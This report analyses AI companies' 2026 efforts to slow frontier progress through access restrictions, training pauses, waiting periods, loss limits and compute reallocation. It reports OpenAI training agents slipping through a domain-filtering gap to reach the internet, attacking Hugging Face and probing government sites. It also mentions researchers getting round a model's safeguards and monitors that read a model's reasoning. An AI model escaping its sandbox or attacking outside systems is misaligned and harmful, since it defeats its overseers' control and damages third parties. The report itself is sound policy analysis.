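In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training on Claude's outputs without permission. It said they had used many fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges. The same month, OpenAI told a US congressional committee that DeepSeek was still distilling American models. Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accused and support tighter controls on China, so they have an interest in these claims being believed.

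Copying seems to have mattered more for some of the three than for others, judging by Anthropic's own numbers. Anthropic attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, a fifth of the number of examples in the R1 experiment, and more than 13 million to MiniMax. Even 16 million exchanges of 2,000 tokens each would come to 32 billion tokens, about 0.1% of DeepSeek-V4's pretraining data. A rival could use that much data to improve post-training but would still need its own pretrained model.

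The gap between closed models and open-weight ones, whose parameters anyone can download, gives independent but indirect evidence. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average. In January 2026 it estimated that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. Gaps this short would be expected if followers copied the leaders' outputs, but also if they read the same research, bought similar data and found similar methods. Neither estimate can separate these explanations.

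Both estimates compare models that outsiders could test. If those lags still hold, and the best internal model is three to four months ahead of the best public one, the best downloadable model may be seven to eleven months behind the best internal model.

Withholding a model deprives rivals of its outputs while the restriction lasts. For models of Mythos Preview's general ability, that was about nine weeks. Anthropic also tried a narrower restriction. Fable 5 has safeguards against helping develop frontier language models, and the company at first planned not to tell users when these safeguards redirected a request to a weaker model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Anthropic reversed this decision after a backlash. The company said it was concerned about accelerating AI development, while critics suspected that it wanted to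 avoid helping competitors, though the safeguard would serve both purposes.

### When a government decides who may use a model

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 three days after releasing it. The US government had issued an export control directive on 12 June that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even if they worked for Anthropic in the United States. According to the Center for AI Safety, the order reportedly followed a warning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to such methods, and that Fable's protections were much better than any earlier model's.

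The directive covered only foreigners, but Anthropic complied by suspending both models for all customers. In its guide to the case, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises AI companies and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls on users' nationality. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that access to Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. The suspension had lasted 19 days.

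The directive affected foreign researchers as well as customers. A laboratory that employs many of them loses part of the benefit of internal use when they are barred from its best model. A long ban could slow research even if the laboratory kept all its processors and data. This one was short, and by August Anthropic had a public model that scored 4.7 points higher than Fable 5.

Other measures mainly affect when a model is released. An executive order that President Trump signed shortly before Fable 5 came out asks companies to give the government new models 30 days before general release. Amodei wants a law that would let the government block the release of any model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary decisions. He would extend the same power to internal use and training. A draft bill in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would override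 local laws on developing AI but keep local laws on deploying it. If it passed in that form, local governments could restrict who uses a model in their area but not how a laboratory trains it.

A government may still be using a model that the public can't use. According to the Center for AI Safety, the Financial Times reported that the US National Security Agency was conducting cyberattacks with Mythos.

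### Downloadable weights can't be recalled

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 everywhere because the model ran only on computers that it or its partners controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights (its parameters) gives up that power. It can remove the files from its website and change the licence for later versions, but it can't delete the copies that people have already downloaded. Users can also train the model further, which may remove its safeguards, and they can see its full token probabilities, which makes distillation easier.

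Governments can still restrict the companies that host an open-weight model, or the sale of processors to run it. A large model needs many processors. At one byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V4's larger version takes up 1.6 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive but would fill the memory of 20 processors with 80 gigabytes each. Compute therefore still limits who can use an open-weight model after its developer has lost control of it.

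Publishing a model's weights lets others use its capabilities and can also help them build new models, as Llama did in the rewriting experiments and Qwen did for Apertus. This helps universities and smaller companies catch up, but it does less for frontier laboratories, which have stronger models of their own.

Weights can also leak or be stolen. In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers only, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly online. A thief who obtained the weights of an unreleased model would have its full capability at once, without paying for its training or needing to distil it. Withholding a model therefore protects against misuse only as well as the laboratory protects the weights. Anthropic has tightened its security to make its models harder to steal, and Amodei gave better protection of the weights as one reason for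 delaying its next model.

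## How much do training pauses and waiting periods slow progress?

A laboratory that isn't ready to protect a model can delay training it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both held back large training runs that they had the processors to carry out. Their decisions are the most direct test so far of whether control can limit AI when compute does not. Forecasters estimate that Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, mainly because its research continues in the meantime.

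### OpenAI's pause in September

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got onto the internet during a training run. It was practising searches on a stored copy of the web when it found a gap in the domain-name filtering that let it reach a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and then, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had closed the gap and tested the repair.

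Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after 11 days. The full pause may have been shorter, because *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) dates the decision to about 25 September. The pause did not cover weaker models.

OpenAI had also stopped training for two weeks in late July, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) takes the September incident as a sign that the security improvements from the first pause were not enough.

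The two pauses add up to at most 25 days, too short to show clearly in the published figures. Cotra and Denain estimate that OpenAI's loss has been falling by 0.156 a year. If pretraining progress had stopped completely for 25 days, the loss would be about 0.011 higher. That is just over a third of the gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the company's best unreleased model. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two pauses and GPT-6.2 Astra within two months of the second.

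OpenAI's leaders wrote that the September pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But the company was short of processors for its customers. Nine days before the incident, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Any processors that the pause freed for customers would have reduced the competitive harm.

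The procedures OpenAI has added since then could slow it more than the pause did, because they apply to every model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier RL run. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out safeguards for research, use by staff and public release, with a review before a model moves to the next stage. OpenAI's frontier training now runs offline. A monitor stops a job automatically if the model reaches the internet, and staff can halt a model's output within 35 seconds, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Training offline may also have a lasting drawback, since models can no longer practise on live websites.

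### What Anthropic delayed and what it continued

Anthropic delayed a training run without an incident prompting it. Amodei wrote that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment (how reliably it does what its developers intend). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further if necessary.

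Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day waiting period after it trains a model that advances the frontier. During that time, its researchers will not use the model to improve the capabilities of later ones. The company's separate pause on general releases does not restrict this internal use.

| Measure | Length | What stops | What continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's September pause | Up to 11 days | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | Work on weaker models |
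| Anthropic's pretraining delay | At least 6 weeks | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller-scale research and use of existing models |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days for each frontier model | Use of the new model in capabilities research | The same research with older models |

A delay slows progress only if the company would otherwise have started sooner. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), one reader suspects that Anthropic may have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent these weeks on post-training anyway. Another replies that someone inside the company would probably reveal it if the pause were a pretence. Outsiders can't yet tell which of them is right.

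### Why six weeks shrinks to a few days

Lifland estimates the median effect of the pretraining delay at 2 to 3 days, based on a simulation by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when advanced AI will arrive. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The simulation measures progress by effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. Research improves efficiency at a speed that depends on the number of researchers, the compute for experiments and the help that AI provides. Better AI provides more help, so progress speeds up further progress. To relate effective compute to ability, the group relies heavily on METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that models can complete.

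The delay shrinks because research continues during the pause. In January, Anthropic can train its model with everything its researchers have found since November. Training will start six weeks late, but the model should be better than the one the company would have trained in the autumn. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) calls these unused improvements an overhang. A company that resumes training can use all of them at once and quickly get close to where it would have been without the pause.

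What the company cannot recover is the help its researchers would have had from the new model during those six weeks. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let s be how many times faster research would go with the new model than with the models that staff already have. Going without it for 42 days then costs:

days lost = 42 × (1 − 1/s)

| Effect of the new model on research speed | Days lost |
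|---|---|
| 6% faster (s = 1.06) | 2.4 |
| 25% faster (s = 1.25) | 8.4 |
| 50% faster (s = 1.5) | 14 |
| Twice as fast (s = 2) | 21 |
| All research stops during the delay | 42 |

This is much cruder than the AI Futures Project's simulation, but it gives the same 2 to 3 days if the new model would make research 5% to 8% faster. That speedup may be too low, since most of the METR staff who studied Anthropic thought its progress on well-specified tasks had become roughly twice as fast. If AI caused all of that acceleration, and three generations of models contributed equally, each made research about 26% faster. Going without the next generation for six weeks would then delay progress by almost nine days. If AI caused less than half of the acceleration, as Tadepalli argues, the delay would be less than five days.

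The estimated delay therefore depends most on the assumption that research continues. If it does, plausible changes to the other numbers give a delay of between a few days and a couple of weeks. Halting all research would delay progress by the full six weeks.

The calculation also assumes that researchers can keep finding improvements without a large training run. But some methods help only at large scale, and some problems appear only at that scale. If Anthropic has to wait until January to discover them, it will lose more than a few days.

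### Is six weeks a long time in a close race?

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another, or more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If a rival is three months behind, six weeks is almost half the lead.

Amodei is concerned with Anthropic's position against its rivals, while Lifland is concerned with when AI becomes dangerous. If Anthropic's next model is late, the company has an older one to sell and use in the meantime, and a competitor may overtake it. But the date on which AI becomes dangerous depends on research over a much longer period, so a delay can be expensive for Anthropic and still hardly change that date.

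Lifland's measure is the relevant one for what limits AI capability. Amodei's argument explains why such delays are rare and short, since a company that delays bears much of the burden even if the world gains only a few extra days.

### Waiting periods of 14 days or 60 to 90

Amodei wants the law to require the waiting period. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a new frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future ones, and a government agency could extend the period. The aim is to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which each model builds its successor without human involvement.

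Lifland estimates how much this would delay both AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A repeated 14-day wait thus delays progress more than a single delay of six weeks. The formula above helps to explain why. If a new model makes research only 6% faster, waiting 14 days for it delays progress by less than one day. The delay is a week if the model doubles the speed of research, and nearly 13 days if it makes research ten times faster. The rule has little effect now but would have a larger one as AI takes over more of the research.

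These estimates rest on assumptions that favor the proposal. For the longer period, Lifland assumes that the law takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models that are significantly more capable, so a company could avoid it by improving its models in steps too small to count. The 14-day figures assume that the rule stays in force throughout, but Anthropic has so far adopted it only as an experiment.

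### A shared limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal would restrict the model itself. Developers would agree not to train a model below a certain loss until they had reached a stated safety milestone, such as a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. They would then set the next limit. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the company has not specified the exact threshold.

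Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's test. The company's best unreleased model reached 0.732 in November. If the loss fell by 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. A limit in that range would start to restrict OpenAI early in 2027, however much compute it had.

According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), Kaplan accepts that loss is a useful research tool but sees three problems with using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect the gains from RL. A company can change its measured loss by adjusting the training mix or the test format. And a cap on pretraining would push companies toward more RL, which may be more dangerous.

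OpenAI progressed from GPT-4o to o3 at almost the same loss, which supports the objection about RL. Larsen and colleagues think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's pretrained models into an AI that can automate AI research. If they are right, a limit on loss would delay that milestone only a little.

Larsen and colleagues also give an extreme example of gaming, in which a developer trains a model never to write the letter "Z". The model would then give zero probability to every word containing that letter, which would make its measured loss infinite but leave its other abilities almost unchanged. An inspector would notice this trick at once, but subtler versions could hide a model's real ability. Inspectors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model further to bring out concealed abilities.

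Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic divides text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, two models might predict a word equally well, each with a total loss of 1.2. If one model treats the word as a single token and the other as three, their losses per token are 1.2 and 0.4. Measuring loss per character on a shared text would remove this difference, and Larsen and colleagues think an outside body could easily assemble such a text.

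Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Pachocki also wants limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than it may appear. But each added measure gives companies another definition to argue over, and a single number is easier to enforce. Larsen and colleagues support a loss limit, despite its faults, as one part of a broader set of rules.

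### Moving compute from research to customers

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose limiting capabilities research directly. In their example, a company cuts this research from 66% to 20% of its compute and increases the share used to serve customers to 51%. Their definition of capabilities research includes training stronger models, experiments on algorithms and data, and any use of AI that supports this work.

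The company would log and classify every job on its processors and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen admit that a company under pressure could defeat the basic version, for instance by mislabelling capabilities research or using processors it does not report. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6%. Some of the groundwork exists, since Anthropic has published a snapshot of how it allocates compute.

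Cutting research's share of compute from 66% to 20% would leave 30% of the original research compute. By Tadepalli's equation, software progress would then run at 0.30^0.45, or about 58%, of its former speed, so a year's progress would take about 20 months. If training runs shrank in proportion, their size would also be set back by about nine months, given the usual fivefold growth a year.

This effect is far larger than that of Anthropic's delay, and it comes from restricting research as well as training. The company would also lose less revenue than under a pause on sales, because more processors would serve customers. But the limit is set as a share of the company's processors, and their number is growing. Once a company had 3.3 times as many processors, 20% of them would provide as much research compute as 66% did before. A lasting limit would have to tighten as companies expand, or cap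 the absolute amount of research compute.

The company could also quickly switch the processors back to research, so this proposal creates an overhang too. The overhang here is compute, while a limit on loss leaves unused methods and a waiting period leaves unused models. The favourable comparisons between these proposals come mostly from a small group of people. Larsen co-wrote both the compute proposal and the assessment that ranks a limit on loss below other options.

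### One company, every company, or the law

When one company pauses, it delays overall progress by no more than its lead. Suppose the leader is two weeks ahead and stops all work for six. Its rival reaches the same capability two weeks after the leader would have, and the other four weeks only change the order of the companies. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) reports that Anthropic has made the same point, saying that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is".

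Amodei nevertheless thinks one company can influence the others. He asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them, and says those employers often become more interested in the same practices. Mowshowitz (2026) replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's race for the lead makes its rivals race too. He adds that a company can also set an example from second place, as Amodei admits. It is too early to know whether anyone will copy the six-week delay.

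If every leading company accepted the same limit, none would fall behind the others by obeying it, and the frontier would slow as much as the companies did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed a coordinated voluntary pause at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui, who expects agreement to be difficult. An agreement among American companies alone could slow the frontier only until Chinese developers caught up. If those developers are 6 to 12 months behind and keep their pace, they would reach the frontier within a year of a complete stop.

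Lifland disagrees with Amodei mainly on this point. Amodei believes companies can make the risks very small by building more slowly, and he considers a complete stop neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making AI safe will take many years of slower progress, far more than the American lead allows. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

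A law would bind companies that did not volunteer and stop those that did from quietly changing their minds. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that bank inspectors have influence only because a government can impose serious penalties, whereas Anthropic's invited evaluators cannot impose them. He also notes that Anthropic did not postpone its stock market debut despite Amodei's concerns. Amodei's proposals partly meet this criticism, because he wants federal rules that states may exceed and would keep companies liable for harm even when they have complied. Mowshowitz agrees with both points.

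Such a law does not seem close. Condon reported that after OpenAI's September pause, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for restrictions are growing. Until a law passes, Anthropic can shorten its delay or drop its waiting period whenever it chooses, and OpenAI decides for itself when its models are safe enough to train.
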